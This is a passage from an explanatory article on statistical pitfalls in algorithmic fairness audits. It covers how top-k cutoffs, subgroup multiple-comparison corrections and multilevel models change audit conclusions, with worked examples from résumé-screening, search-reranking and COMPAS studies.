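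Fairness audits need better null hypotheses for the same reason. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing an applicant's name often pushed the résumé out of the top-ranked group, and that this happened about as often when the new name was associated with the same race and gender. A test of the null hypothesis that the ranking doesn't change would easily reject it, and the result would remain significant after any correction, even though much of the effect is a general sensitivity to names. The auditor should test whether changing the group matters more than changing the name within a group.

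Xu's image audit includes a similar control. Changing the lightness of the skin in a real photograph lowered its LAION-Aesthetics score, but changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score 0.81 times as much, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The interval is too wide to show that the two effects are equal, but the result gives little reason to think that the scorer is especially sensitive to skin. On synthetic faces, the same scorer had shown a strong preference for darker skin that remained significant after correction. On real faces, the preference was slightly towards lighter skin and about one-seventh as large. Xu concludes that the strong preference came mainly from how the image generator drew the faces.

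## What changes when an audit counts only the top k?

Auditors often choose a number k and examine only the top k items in a ranked list. The items may be candidates, such as job applicants when a recruiter will interview only the top ten. They may also be the features in an explanation, ordered by the size of their attributions, or possible evaluation pairs, ordered by similarity. Changing k changes both the amount of data and the quantity the auditor measures, so two cutoffs can give different answers without either being wrong.

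Suppose a hiring tool ranks 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups. The p-value in each row is the chance that a random order would split the top k at least as unevenly.

| Cutoff | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap in selection rates | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.8 points | 0.34 |
| Top 100 | 60 | 40 | 4 points | 0.045 |
| Top 500 | 260 | 240 | 4 points | 0.23 |

The top 10 has the most lopsided split, but ten people are too few to rule out chance. The gap in the top 500 isn't significant either, because positions 101 to 500 hold 200 people from each group, which adds random variation without adding to the gap. At k = 1,000, the gap is zero whatever the tool does, because everyone is selected.

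When an audit counts how often a feature appears in the top k, its verdict can depend on k even without noise. If postcode is the fourth most important feature in every explanation for one group and the sixth in every explanation for the other, it appears in the top five in 100% of the first group's explanations and 0% of the second's. For both groups, it is never in the top three and always in the top ten, so an audit using either of those cutoffs would find no difference in how often postcode appears.

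When an audit counts only the k closest pairs, a larger k brings in worse matches. Suppose the model is fair and there are 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, of which the closest 100 match perfectly. In the other 900, the men earn more than the women, which produces a 5-point approval gap. An audit of the closest 100 pairs finds no gap, but an audit of all 1,000 finds a gap of 4.5 points, with p around 0.001 if a fifth of the pairs are discordant.

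### Checking every position in a ranking

A ranking that looks balanced in the top 40 may not be balanced in the top 10, which matters because recruiters stop reading at different points. FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) therefore tests every stopping point up to k. The auditor chooses a target share for the protected group. The paper defines a fair ranking as one where each position goes to a protected candidate with that probability, independently of the other positions. For the first i positions, the test computes the chance that a fair ranking would contain as few protected candidates as the audited ranking, or fewer. If that chance is at or below α for any i, the ranking fails.

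Take a target share of 0.5 and α = 0.1. A fair ranking has no protected candidates in its first three positions 12.5% of the time, which is acceptable, and none in its first four 6.25% of the time, which is not. So the top four must include at least one. The same calculation for each position gives the first row of minimum counts:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
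| Minimum, level 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum, level 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each check has a false-positive rate below 10%, but a fair ranking has several chances to fail. The first failure comes at position 4 with probability 6.25%, at position 7 with probability 3.1%, and at position 9 with probability 3.5%, so the total probability of failing is 12.9%.

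Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the level at each position until the total is no more than α. They give an efficient way to compute the total, so a program can search for the right level. With only ten positions, no level gives exactly 10%, because the minimum counts are whole numbers. The total is 11.1% at levels just above 0.0625 and 7.5% at levels just below it. An auditor would therefore use a level such as 0.06, which gives the second row.

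For longer rankings with the same target and α, Zehlike and colleagues report adjusted levels of 0.0313 for 40 positions, 0.0207 for 100 and 0.0096 for 1,000. Bonferroni would require 0.0025, 0.001 and 0.0001, which is far too strict here because successive tests cover almost the same people, as with the top 39 and the top 40.

The choice of cutoff can change an audit's result. In January 2017, a search for "market research analyst" on the job platform XING returned two men in the top 10 and 17 in the top 40, with positions 11 to 40 split evenly between men and women. If the target is half men, a single test of the top 10 gives p = 0.055 and a single test of the top 40 gives p = 0.21. At α = 0.1, the top 10 fails and the top 40 passes.

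When an auditor tests every position, the result also depends on how many positions the auditor plans to check. An auditor who plans to check ten uses a significance level of 0.06 and fails this ranking for having only two men in the top 10. An auditor who plans to check 40 uses 0.0313 and passes the same ten positions. The auditor therefore has to decide how many positions to check before seeing the list.

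The target share matters at least as much. It is set by a law or a voluntary commitment, and the test doesn't check whether it is appropriate. If men make up a third of the qualified analysts and the target is one half, a ranking's failure to meet the target is little evidence of how the platform treats men.

### How many résumés count as selected?

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an early résumé audit of language models. It tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two documents are. Wilson and Caliskan put names typical of Black or White men and women on more than 500 résumés from nine occupations and compared the résumés with job descriptions. They used a single cutoff, counting the most similar 10% as selected. They ran one race test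 and one gender test for each combination of model and occupation, making 27 of each. White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of the race tests. Male names were ahead in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%.

The design may make the result sensitive to that 10%. There were 20 résumés for secondary school teachers, each with 80 different names, so a job description had 1,600 versions to rank and 160 to select. In an extreme case, the content of a résumé always outweighs the name, but a White name always adds a little to the similarity. The top 160 are then all 80 versions of the two best résumés, and exactly half have White names. If the same model is audited with a cutoff of 12.5%, the extra 40 places all go to versions of the third-best résumé with White names. That makes 120 White names out of 200, and a chi-squared test gives p = 0.005. Real similarity scores overlap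 more than this, so the jump would be smaller, but results at a few nearby cutoffs would show whether it matters.

The race result may cover more than one cutoff. Wilson and Caliskan also report that Black names were ahead in 8.6% of tests, but 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which isn't a whole number of tests. Three cutoffs would produce 81 tests, and 8.6% fits 7 out of 81, while 85.1% fits 69 out of 81. They also mention preferences "at any threshold", although the only cutoff they describe is 10%. A misprint could also explain the 8.6% figure.

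The choice of names changed which group came out ahead. When Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about as common in a large text collection as the Black names, Black names were favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Some later audits don't fix the share of applicants selected. Gao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no on each résumé, so each model in effect sets its own cutoff by how readily it answers yes. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. If one model approves most applicants and the other only a few, the two gaps apply to different parts of the applicant pool.

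*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares ratings of résumés with and without names. One model, Gemini-fast, gave an underqualified résumé a lower rating when it had a male or female name than when it had none. Another, DeepSeek-fast, gave a human-resources résumé a higher rating only when the name was female. The first effect would probably never affect a shortlist of the best candidates, but the second could change who is on it. Ratings are more useful to an auditor than yes-or-no answers because the auditor can calculate the gap at any cutoff afterwards.

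### A fixed cutoff of ten search results

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) used a fixed cutoff of 10 and tested for equivalence. It studied six rerankers, which are models that reorder an initial list of search results. Three of them write out reasoning before they judge relevance. The documents were Wikipedia articles labeled for attributes such as gender and geography. The fairness score gives more weight to higher positions and compares the attention each group of articles gets with a target mix. A perfect match scores 1.

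Reranking often made results much more relevant, and one model raised relevance from 0.247 to 0.567 on a scale of 0 to 1. Fairness hardly changed. Every reranker passed a test for fairness equivalent to that of its initial list, within a margin of 0.05 and with a Holm correction. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness.

The equivalence margin of 0.05 is generous, at two and a half times the range of the reported overall fairness scores. Those scores all lie between 0.333 and 0.353, even when lists built from articles already known to be relevant are included. The tests also compare each reranker with its starting list, so two rerankers that are each within 0.05 of the same list could still differ from each other by almost 0.10. The measured differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models are much smaller, mostly below 0.01, but a direct equivalence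 test between them would support the conclusion better.

The cutoff may be one reason the scores are so low and so similar, because ten articles can't match a target spread over many combinations of groups. With 100 equally common combinations and equal weight on every position, the best possible score would be about 0.24 for ten articles and 0.39 for 20. If a similar limit applies here, a difference of 0.05 is a large part of what any reranker could achieve. Samuel and colleagues repeated the evaluation at a cutoff of 20 and reached the same conclusion. This is only mildly reassuring because the top 20 includes the top 10 and the first ten positions carry the most weight.

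### Are the top k features really the top k?

SHAP and LIME usually estimate attributions from random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can give different top five features. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for whether the observed top k would be the same with unlimited sampling.

The check compares every feature in the top k with every feature outside it. Each comparison gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the inside feature is no more important than the outside one, adjusted because the same data determined which feature looked more important. The set passes if every p-value is at most α. With 20 features and k = 5 there are 75 comparisons, but α does not have to be divided by 75. If the set is wrong, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the set can pass only if the test wrongly rejects it, which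 happens with probability at most α.

To check the order as well, they test the top feature against all the others, then the second against every feature ranked below it, and stop at the first failure.

The hardest comparison is usually between the last feature in and the first one out. For SHAP values that the explainer samples separately for each feature, the number of samples each of the two needs is roughly

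$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 (s_1^2+s_2^2)$$

where d is the difference between their attributions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples, and α is 0.05. If d is 0.01 and both standard deviations are 0.1, n is about 770. Halving d raises it to about 3,070. So an auditor may be able to confirm a top five but not a top four, if the fourth and fifth features are nearly tied and the sixth is far behind. (These numbers give only about a 50% chance of success, for the same reason that a result at exactly p = 0.05 does.)

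Goldwasser and Hooker ran the tests on five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 repetitions per case. The highest rate of false confirmations for any case was 4% at α = 0.05, 8% at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 0.2. The tests assume normal and independent attributions, and these results suggest that mild violations do little harm. But the tests could often confirm very little. On German Credit at α = 0.05, they failed to confirm even the most important feature in more than a quarter of cases.

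Sampling until the top k passes inflates the error rate, just as adding pairs until a gap is significant does. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. The first discards the old samples for any two features whose order is in doubt and draws new ones. Its highest error rates were 10% at α = 0.1 and 20% at α = 0.2, both at the limit. The second uses a test that stays valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results. It made no errors at α = 0.1, but it failed to confirm the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets within its sampling budget.

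When LIME selects k features one at a time, each selection has to be tested at α/k. The procedure draws fresh random data at each step until one feature clearly ranks first, so it has k chances to confirm the wrong feature. For five features and α = 0.1, each step uses 0.02. The highest error rate at that α was 6% for two features and zero for five, though on two datasets the procedure never confirmed all five. Goldwasser and Hooker note that an ordinary regression version of LIME, which estimates all the features together, wouldn't need to divide α.

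All these tests deal with noise in one person's explanation. An auditor who counts how often postcode reaches the top three for each group still has to test the difference between the groups. Unstable explanations tend to make a real difference harder to detect, and they could create a false one if they are less stable for one group than for another.

### Counting the best explanations

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability*, apply a cutoff to people instead of features. They score the quality of each person's explanation, label the top K percent as high quality, and compare the groups:

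$$\Delta_{\text{REF}} = |P(\text{high quality} \mid \text{group 0}) - P(\text{high quality} \mid \text{group 1})|$$

They call this ratio-based explanation fairness. The companion value-based measure is the difference between the groups' average quality scores within the top K percent. Popoola and Sheppard class both as measures of procedural fairness, alongside EDiff, but both measures compare the quality of the explanations, not the similarity of the reasons.

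Zhao and colleagues report results for one K and don't state its value. Under the formula, the largest possible ratio-based difference depends on K. With two groups of equal size, it is 20 points at K = 10%, 100 points at K = 50% and zero at K = 100%, so a difference of 10 points is half the maximum at K = 10% but a tenth of it at K = 50%.

Their quality score makes the dependence stronger. They remove the most important feature and check whether the prediction changes from right to wrong, so a person's score can only be 1, 0 or −1. Large numbers of people are tied, and the cutoff often falls in the middle of a tie. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 in group 0 and 10 in group 1 score 1, and everyone else scores 0. If chance decides the ties, the expected results are:

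| K | High quality, group 0 | High quality, group 1 | Ratio-based difference | Value-based difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.3 points | 0 |
| 15% | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0 |
| 30% | 34.1% | 25.9% | 8.2 points | 0.20 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

An auditor could get a difference of zero from either measure by choosing a convenient K. Here the average score over everyone (0.20 against 0.10) is simpler and needs no cutoff.

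This makes the published comparisons hard to interpret. On German Credit, an ordinary neural network had a ratio-based difference of 4.5 points, while the method Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce such differences had 10.0. The ordinary network's decisions were much less fair, with a gap of 39.8 points between men and women, compared with 7.2 for Zhao and colleagues' method. Testing a few more values of K would show whether the ordinary network's explanations were fairer or only looked fairer at that K.

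### Choosing k, or testing them all

The simplest remedy is to fix k before looking at the results, preferably at the number people will use. If the employer always interviews 100 applicants, then k = 100 is the right choice, and p = 0.045 in the first example is significant without correction. But an auditor who tried the top 10, the top 100 and the top 500 and reported only the best result would overstate the evidence. The maximum-statistic method gives a corrected p-value of about 0.10 for the three tests together.

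If nobody knows where users will stop, the auditor can plot the gap at every cutoff in a range, such as 10 to 500, and draw a band around zero that applies to the whole curve. The maximum-statistic method sets the band's width, in standard errors, so that the largest gap on the curve exceeds it in only 5% of shuffles.

For 1,000 applicants and this range, the band extends roughly 3 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a single cutoff and 3.9 for a Bonferroni correction over all 491 cutoffs. The gap in the top 100 is 2.1 standard errors, so it is inside the band. In an audit like Wilson and Caliskan's, the auditor should shuffle names only among versions of the same résumé, so that differences in content aren't mistaken for differences between groups.

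Testing the maximum over k uses the same shuffles as the band and leads to the same verdict, since the curve leaves the band exactly when its largest value is significant. The test gives a single p-value, which suits a pass-or-fail rule, while the plot also shows at which values of k the gap appears. Zehlike and colleagues' adjusted test is similar to both but one-sided.

When the system's use determines k, I would fix k at that value and also publish the curve of results across cutoffs. An audit that covers every cutoff has less power at the one that matters most.

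For features and pairs, the auditor can often avoid using k. Comparing the full attributions for postcode keeps the information that a top-five count loses. For pairs, the auditor can replace k with a maximum distance set before anyone sees the decisions.

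## How should an auditor correct across many subgroups, and when is correction a mistake?

A hiring tool can approve women as often as men, and Black applicants as often as white ones, and still reject Black women more often than white women. Auditors look for such gaps by combining attributes, but every attribute they add creates more groups and leaves fewer people in each.

Suppose an auditor has records of 6,000 applicants, divided evenly among the groups, and compares each group's approval rate with a fixed target of 50%. The last two columns show the chance of detecting a group whose true rate is 40%.

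| Attributes crossed | Groups | People per group | Power, no correction | Power, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and five races | 10 | 600 | over 99% | 98% |
| The same, and three age bands | 30 | 200 | 81% | 37% |
| The same, and disability | 60 | 100 | 52% | 9% |

With 60 groups, small numbers alone bring the power down to 52%, and the correction takes it from there to 9%.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes two ways that fairness measures fail under these conditions. Some combine the groups' raw estimates, which become meaningless as the groups shrink. Others make estimation possible by lowering the standard of fairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a measure that arguably lowers the standard, because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. A 30-point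 gap against a group that makes up 1% of applicants then counts as 0.3 points.

### Certifying and flagging

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) define a group's gap as the difference between its average and a target, such as the average for everyone. They distinguish certifying a group, which means establishing that its gap stays within a bound, from flagging it, which means reporting that its gap exceeds a tolerance.

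Certificates have to hold for all groups at once, so this task controls the family-wise error rate. The bounds come from the bootstrap. In simplified form, the auditor finds upper bounds like this:

1. Measure every group's gap in the audit data.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size by picking cases at random with replacement, and measure all the gaps again.
3. For each group, calculate how far the new gap falls below the original, in standard errors. Record only the largest fall in any group.
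4. Repeat several hundred times, and find the value c that 95% of the recorded falls don't exceed.
5. Add c standard errors to each group's original gap.

As in Westfall and Young's method, taking the maximum accounts for overlap between groups, so c is smaller when the groups share many members. Measuring the falls in units of standard error lets the width of the bounds vary with group size. If the auditor added the same number of percentage points to every gap, that number would have to be large enough for the smallest group, and the bounds for the large groups would be too wide to be useful. For groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, Cherian and Candès replace the standard error with a fixed scale, because a standard error estimated from a few people is unreliable.

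For ten groups that don't overlap, c is about 2.57, compared with 1.64 for a single group. If approval rates are near 50% and a group's measured gap is exactly zero, the auditor needs 660 people in that group to certify that its gap is below 5 points. If it were the only group, 271 would be enough.

The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with 100 to 1,600 cases, bounds that should all have been correct 90% of the time were all correct between 81% and 91% of the time. The lowest rate was with 200 cases, where the chance of at least one wrong bound was 19% instead of the intended 10%.

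For flagging, Cherian and Candès apply Benjamini–Hochberg to one-sided tests of whether each gap exceeds the tolerance. This controls the false discovery rate, a weaker guarantee that they accept because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They prove that the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the target in advance. In 1,000 trials per task on Californian census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below its 10% limit.

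They also audited COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using 6,781 records. They crossed race, sex and age to make 48 groups (elsewhere they say 58) and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. The method flagged the younger groups of African-American defendants, but it also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so an audit of race alone would have missed much of the problem.

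### When a group has only two members

Ferrara and colleagues change the test according to the size of the group. They count the people approved and denied, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal approximation and calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the gap.

Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. They then draw thousands of sets of approval rates that are plausible given those counts, calculate the gap in each set, and take the middle 95% of those gaps. If that interval excludes zero, they report a violation.

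One test set from Adult, a set of US census records, had only two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The normal approximation put their gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too precise for two people. When a model gives everyone in a group the same decision, the estimated variation within the group is zero, so the formula treats the group's rate as almost certain. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the test set, the two methods agreed to within a third of a point.

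But with two people, the prior strongly influences the result. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with a strong one based on the training data, the interval shrank to between −19.5 and 0.0, which is borderline significant.

Some groups are too small to show discrimination however badly a model treats them. If a model denies half of all applicants, it must deny at least nine members of a group of ten before the test reports a violation. If it denies 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them denied. This follows from the flat prior. When all n members are denied, the probability that their true denial rate is below 90% is

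$$0.9^{\,n+1}$$

and the test requires it to be at most 2.5%.

The method adapts to the size of each group but doesn't correct for the number of groups. Adult's five races, four age bands and two sexes make 89 groups, counted singly, in pairs and all together. With calibrated tests, an audit of a perfectly fair model would produce about four false findings. Here too, correction would make discrimination harder to detect in small groups. With Bonferroni and only 30 groups, the smallest group in which discrimination could be detected at a 90% denial rate would grow from 35 people to 67.

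### Tests without resampling

The bootstrap is slow, and two papers from 2026 replace it with empirical likelihood. This method gives every case in the data a weight and measures how unequal the weights must be for the group's gap to equal a hypothetical value, such as zero. If the weights must be very unequal, the data are strong evidence against that value. The auditor compares the result with a chi-squared distribution and doesn't need to estimate the variance separately.

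Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that a simplified version of their method ran a simulation in about a second, compared with 23 minutes for the bootstrap. In that setting, with 2,000 cases and ten groups, the simplified version's 95% regions contained the true gaps only 91.3% of the time. The full version reached 94.1% but took 16 minutes.

Cherian and Candès flag groups with Benjamini–Hochberg, and their proof assumes that the groups don't overlap. In their simulation of false flags, the false-flag rate never exceeded 1.6%. But the simulation had only two groups, for which a correction hardly matters, so it is weak evidence about an audit of 50 groups. Their COMPAS audit uses nested groups, such as African-American men and African-American men under 25, which the proof doesn't cover. Their result for yes-or-no outcomes suggests that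 the overlap probably does little harm.

Their fairness certificate is a bigger problem because, like Wang and colleagues' rule for explanations, it passes a model whenever the test finds no significant gap. This favours developers who supply little data.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use "certification" to mean the opposite, a formal declaration that a gap exceeds the tolerance. They want strong protection against false declarations, because these can damage the organisation accused. For early warnings, where missing a harm may be worse than raising a false alarm, they offer two more sensitive screening tests.

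The simulation divided 1,000 cases among 26 separate groups of about 38 people each and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% after each test. The measured outcome had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. In the middle columns, no group exceeds the tolerance, so any flag is false. In the last two columns, every group exceeds it.

| Test | At least one false flag, all gaps zero | At least one false flag, all gaps at the tolerance | Power, 0.25 above the tolerance | Power, 0.5 above the tolerance |
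|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal declaration | 0% | 5% | 29% | 91% |
| Ordinary t-test | 0% | 3% | 25% | 90% |
| First screening test | 23% | 27% | 32% | 89% |
| Second screening test | 30% | 90% | 59% | 95% |

The formal test has a clearer advantage over the t-test when the data are skewed. With a skewed outcome and gaps 0.10 above the tolerance, its power was 60%, compared with 28% for the t-test.

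The screening tests are hard to recommend because both include a component that compares two random halves of the same group. Those halves have the same expected outcome whatever the gap is, so the component adds only noise, and in large samples it flags 5% of groups that are well within the tolerance. By the paper's formula, the second test flags 12.6% of groups exactly at the tolerance and 74% of groups whose gap is two standard errors above it. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would flag 80% of the groups two standard errors above the tolerance and hardly any groups with no gap. An auditor who wants more sensitivity can therefore use the ordinary test with a higher α.

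Tang and colleagues also compare their formal test with Cherian and Candès's bootstrap on COMPAS. Among defendants with high-risk scores, African-American defendants were more likely than white defendants to reoffend, by at least 2.51 points according to the new test and at least 1.87 according to the bootstrap. They present the higher figure as a stronger result. But their theory requires the target to be known, or estimated with negligible error, and here they estimate it from the white defendants in the same data. The bootstrap recalculates the target in every resample and so allows for that error. Some of the difference may therefore be uncertainty that the new test leaves out. (The two samples also differ in size.)

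### What belongs to one family?

To use any of these methods, an auditor must first choose which tests to correct for together, called a family. A workable rule is to group tests when any of them could lead to the same conclusion. If an auditor will call a model unfair when any of 30 groups shows a significant gap, the 30 tests form one family. If a court has asked only about women over 50, and the auditor planned that test before seeing any results, it can be left uncorrected even if the same document contains 29 others.

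The rule works only if the auditor chooses which subgroups to test before looking at the results. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for auditing medical imaging models, warn against choosing them afterwards. An auditor who tests only the worst-looking of 30 groups has still made 30 comparisons.

They also point out that testing every pair of groups makes the family of tests very large. Thirty groups form 435 pairs. Their toolbox instead compares each group with its complement, the people who differ from it on every attribute, and applies the Holm correction. Women under 25, for example, are compared with men aged 25 or over. That keeps the number of tests at 30, but a gap could then come from sex, age or their combination. The user also sets a minimum group size, which changes the family, so this too should be fixed in advance.

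An auditor may not know the right groups in advance. For example, a model might work badly for people above a certain age, and testing every possible cutoff would add dozens of tests. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) instead sorts people by age, subtracts the average error from each person's error, adds up the results in age order, and tests how far the running total strays from zero. This takes one test for the whole age range. For unordered categories such as occupation, it uses half the data to order the categories and the other half to run the test. Cherian and Candès likewise suggest finding groups in one part of the data and testing them in the rest.

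Auditors can also group tests into families by the kind of measure. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations of unfavourable decisions, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. The prompts included the person's protected attributes, left them out, or changed one of them to a different value. The researchers compared how accurate the explanations were, which features they mentioned and how positive they sounded.

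The study tested each measure separately for every dataset, model and group, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in separate batches for yes-or-no and continuous measures. After correction, 59 differences remained significant: 19 in accuracy, 34 in coverage and six in tone. In one dataset, a predictive model counted one to five years of work experience in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the explanations correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt for 37% of women and 70% of men.

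Correcting each measure's tests in a separate batch is reasonable because the measures capture different things. But the 5% limit then applies to each batch, so the chance of at least one false finding overall grows with the number of batches.

Batches also change which results survive. Suppose an auditor runs ten tests on a model's decisions and ten on its explanations, with these p-values:

- Decisions: 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008, 0.010, 0.018, 0.030, 0.30, 0.60
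- Explanations: 0.012, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.67, 0.81, 0.93

| Families | Findings in decisions | Findings in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two families, Benjamini–Hochberg | 8 | 0 |
| One family, Benjamini–Hochberg | 7 | 1 |
| Two families, Bonferroni | 3 | 0 |
| One family, Bonferroni | 2 | 0 |

When the explanation tests form a separate family, the explanation result of 0.012 is above its cutoff of 0.005 and fails. When the families are merged, the strong decision results raise its cutoff and it passes, but the decision result of 0.030 no longer does. Merging families can only remove findings under Bonferroni, but it can add or remove them under Benjamini–Hochberg, so an auditor who chose the families after seeing the p-values could often choose the audit's main conclusion.

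### The case against routine correction

Some researchers think that auditors should often not correct at all. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that adjustments for multiple comparisons are never needed. Kim, Buto and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *Multiple Comparison Adjustments in Health and Racial Equity Research*. He rejected as untenable the idea that none of the differences under study is real, and he argued that the other comparisons may have no bearing on the one in question. For example, if an auditor finds that a bank denies Black applicants more often, it is hard to see why that evidence should weaken because the auditor also looked at veterans.

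Kim and colleagues, writing for the research programme Evidence for Action, take a more moderate position: they oppose correction as a default but accept that it is sometimes justified. Geneticists have to correct because they test millions of variants and expect almost all of them to have no effect. Researchers on health equity usually have good reasons to expect a difference before they test for it, and missing a real one means hiding an inequity.

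They support this with a simulation of food insecurity among 1,000 people. A group labelled "Other" is worse off than the White group by 0.365 standard deviations, and they then split it into two smaller groups that are equally badly off. They report p-values averaged over 1,000 simulated samples, which are hard to interpret. The group sizes and the true difference imply these chances of detection:

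| Group compared with 430 White people | People | Power, no correction | Power, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" as a single group | 100 | 91% | 81% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 70 | 81% | 63% |
| Indigenous | 30 | 49% | 29% |

Kim and colleagues are right that the correction hides real differences. But for Indigenous people, the split reduces power more than the correction does, and leaving out the correction doesn't restore the power lost to the split.

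They also make the stronger claim that correcting the group-by-group comparisons would be inappropriate after a significant joint test, whose null hypothesis is that all the groups are the same.

This is right when no groups differ, because the joint test then stops 95% of audits before the individual comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. It can fail when some groups do differ. Suppose an auditor compares ten separate groups with a fixed target, and one has a very large gap while the other nine have none. The large gap will almost always make the joint test significant. The auditor then tests the other nine groups at 5% each with no further correction, and the chance of at least one false finding is 37%. The audit would correctly report that the model is unfair to some group, but it would often name a wrong group as well.

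Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed a different alternative in 2012. They fit a multilevel model, which estimates all the gaps together and shrinks each one towards the average, much as MESD does with stability scores. Here the amount of shrinkage depends on how much the groups really seem to vary. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps and s is the standard error of one group's measured gap, the measured gap keeps a weight of

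$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

and the average gets the rest.

Suppose an audit covers 30 groups of 200 people, and each group's gap has a standard error of 3.5 points. The average gap is zero, and one group has a measured gap of 10 points. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 7 points, chance can't account for most of that spread. The weight on the measured gap is then about 0.74, and the group's estimate becomes 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 13.4. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, chance would produce nearly all of the spread. The weight falls to 0.22, and the estimate becomes 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.4. A Bonferroni correction would not count the 10-point gap as significant in either case, because its p-value of 0.005 is above the cutoff of 0.0017.

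So, contrary to Rothman's argument, the other groups are relevant to the one in question, because they show how large the real differences tend to be. The multilevel approach also reduces the exaggeration that comes from reporting the largest gap, which an ordinary correction leaves in place. But it assumes that the groups resemble each other. If the audited model treats 29 groups alike and one small group much worse, the multilevel model will pull that group's estimate towards the others and may hide the problem. The multilevel approach also doesn't guarantee control of the family-wise error rate.

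### Missed harms and false accusations

Whether to correct depends on how many real gaps the auditor expects and how harmful each kind of error is. If three of the 30 groups of 200 people in the earlier example have a real gap of 10 points, an auditor who does not correct finds 2.4 of the three on average and reports 1.35 false gaps. With Bonferroni, the auditor finds 1.1 and reports 0.05 false gaps. The correction avoids 1.3 false findings but misses 1.3 more real ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false accusation is at least as bad as a missed harm. The case for correcting is much stronger if only one group has a real gap, because the correction then avoids about 1.4 false findings and misses only 0.4 more real ones.

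How strict the correction should be depends on what happens after a subgroup is flagged. For screening, Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 10% or even 20% is reasonable, but a flag that leads to a fine or a public accusation calls for control of the family-wise error rate. Auditors who can collect fresh data can screen loosely first, then retest the few flagged groups on the new data with a strict correction.

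A developer who wants to pass an audit has an incentive to add irrelevant tests. Suppose a model has a real gap against women, and a planned test gives p = 0.004. The developer adds a test for each of the 12 birth months, claiming to be thorough. Bonferroni's cutoff for 13 tests is 0.0038, so the developer can report that no gap remained significant after correction. Benjamini–Hochberg has the same cutoff for the smallest p-value, so the gap would remain significant only if other tests also gave small p-values. Splitting women into many small groups would also hide the gap, and would look more legitimate than testing birth months.

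A regulator can remove this incentive by requiring a certificate like Cherian and Candès's, backed by evidence that every gap is within the tolerance. Extra groups tend to raise c and widen all the bounds, and small groups have the widest bounds, so a developer who added unnecessary groups or supplied too few records would make the certificate harder to get.

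## Can an audit name the individual employers that discriminate?

A multilevel model estimates one group's gap partly from the gaps of other groups. Economists have used the same idea to decide which employers to investigate. Their evidence comes from experiments with fictitious job applications, like Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

These experiments cover thousands of jobs but collect very little evidence on each one. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four applications, two with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, to each of 1,112 jobs in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.4% of the applications with white-sounding names and 6.3% of those with Black-sounding names. The 3.1-point gap has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only 7.9% of all applications got a callback, so at least two-thirds of the jobs produced no callbacks.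 The same average gap could also arise if every employer discriminated a little, or if a few discriminated heavily and the rest not at all.

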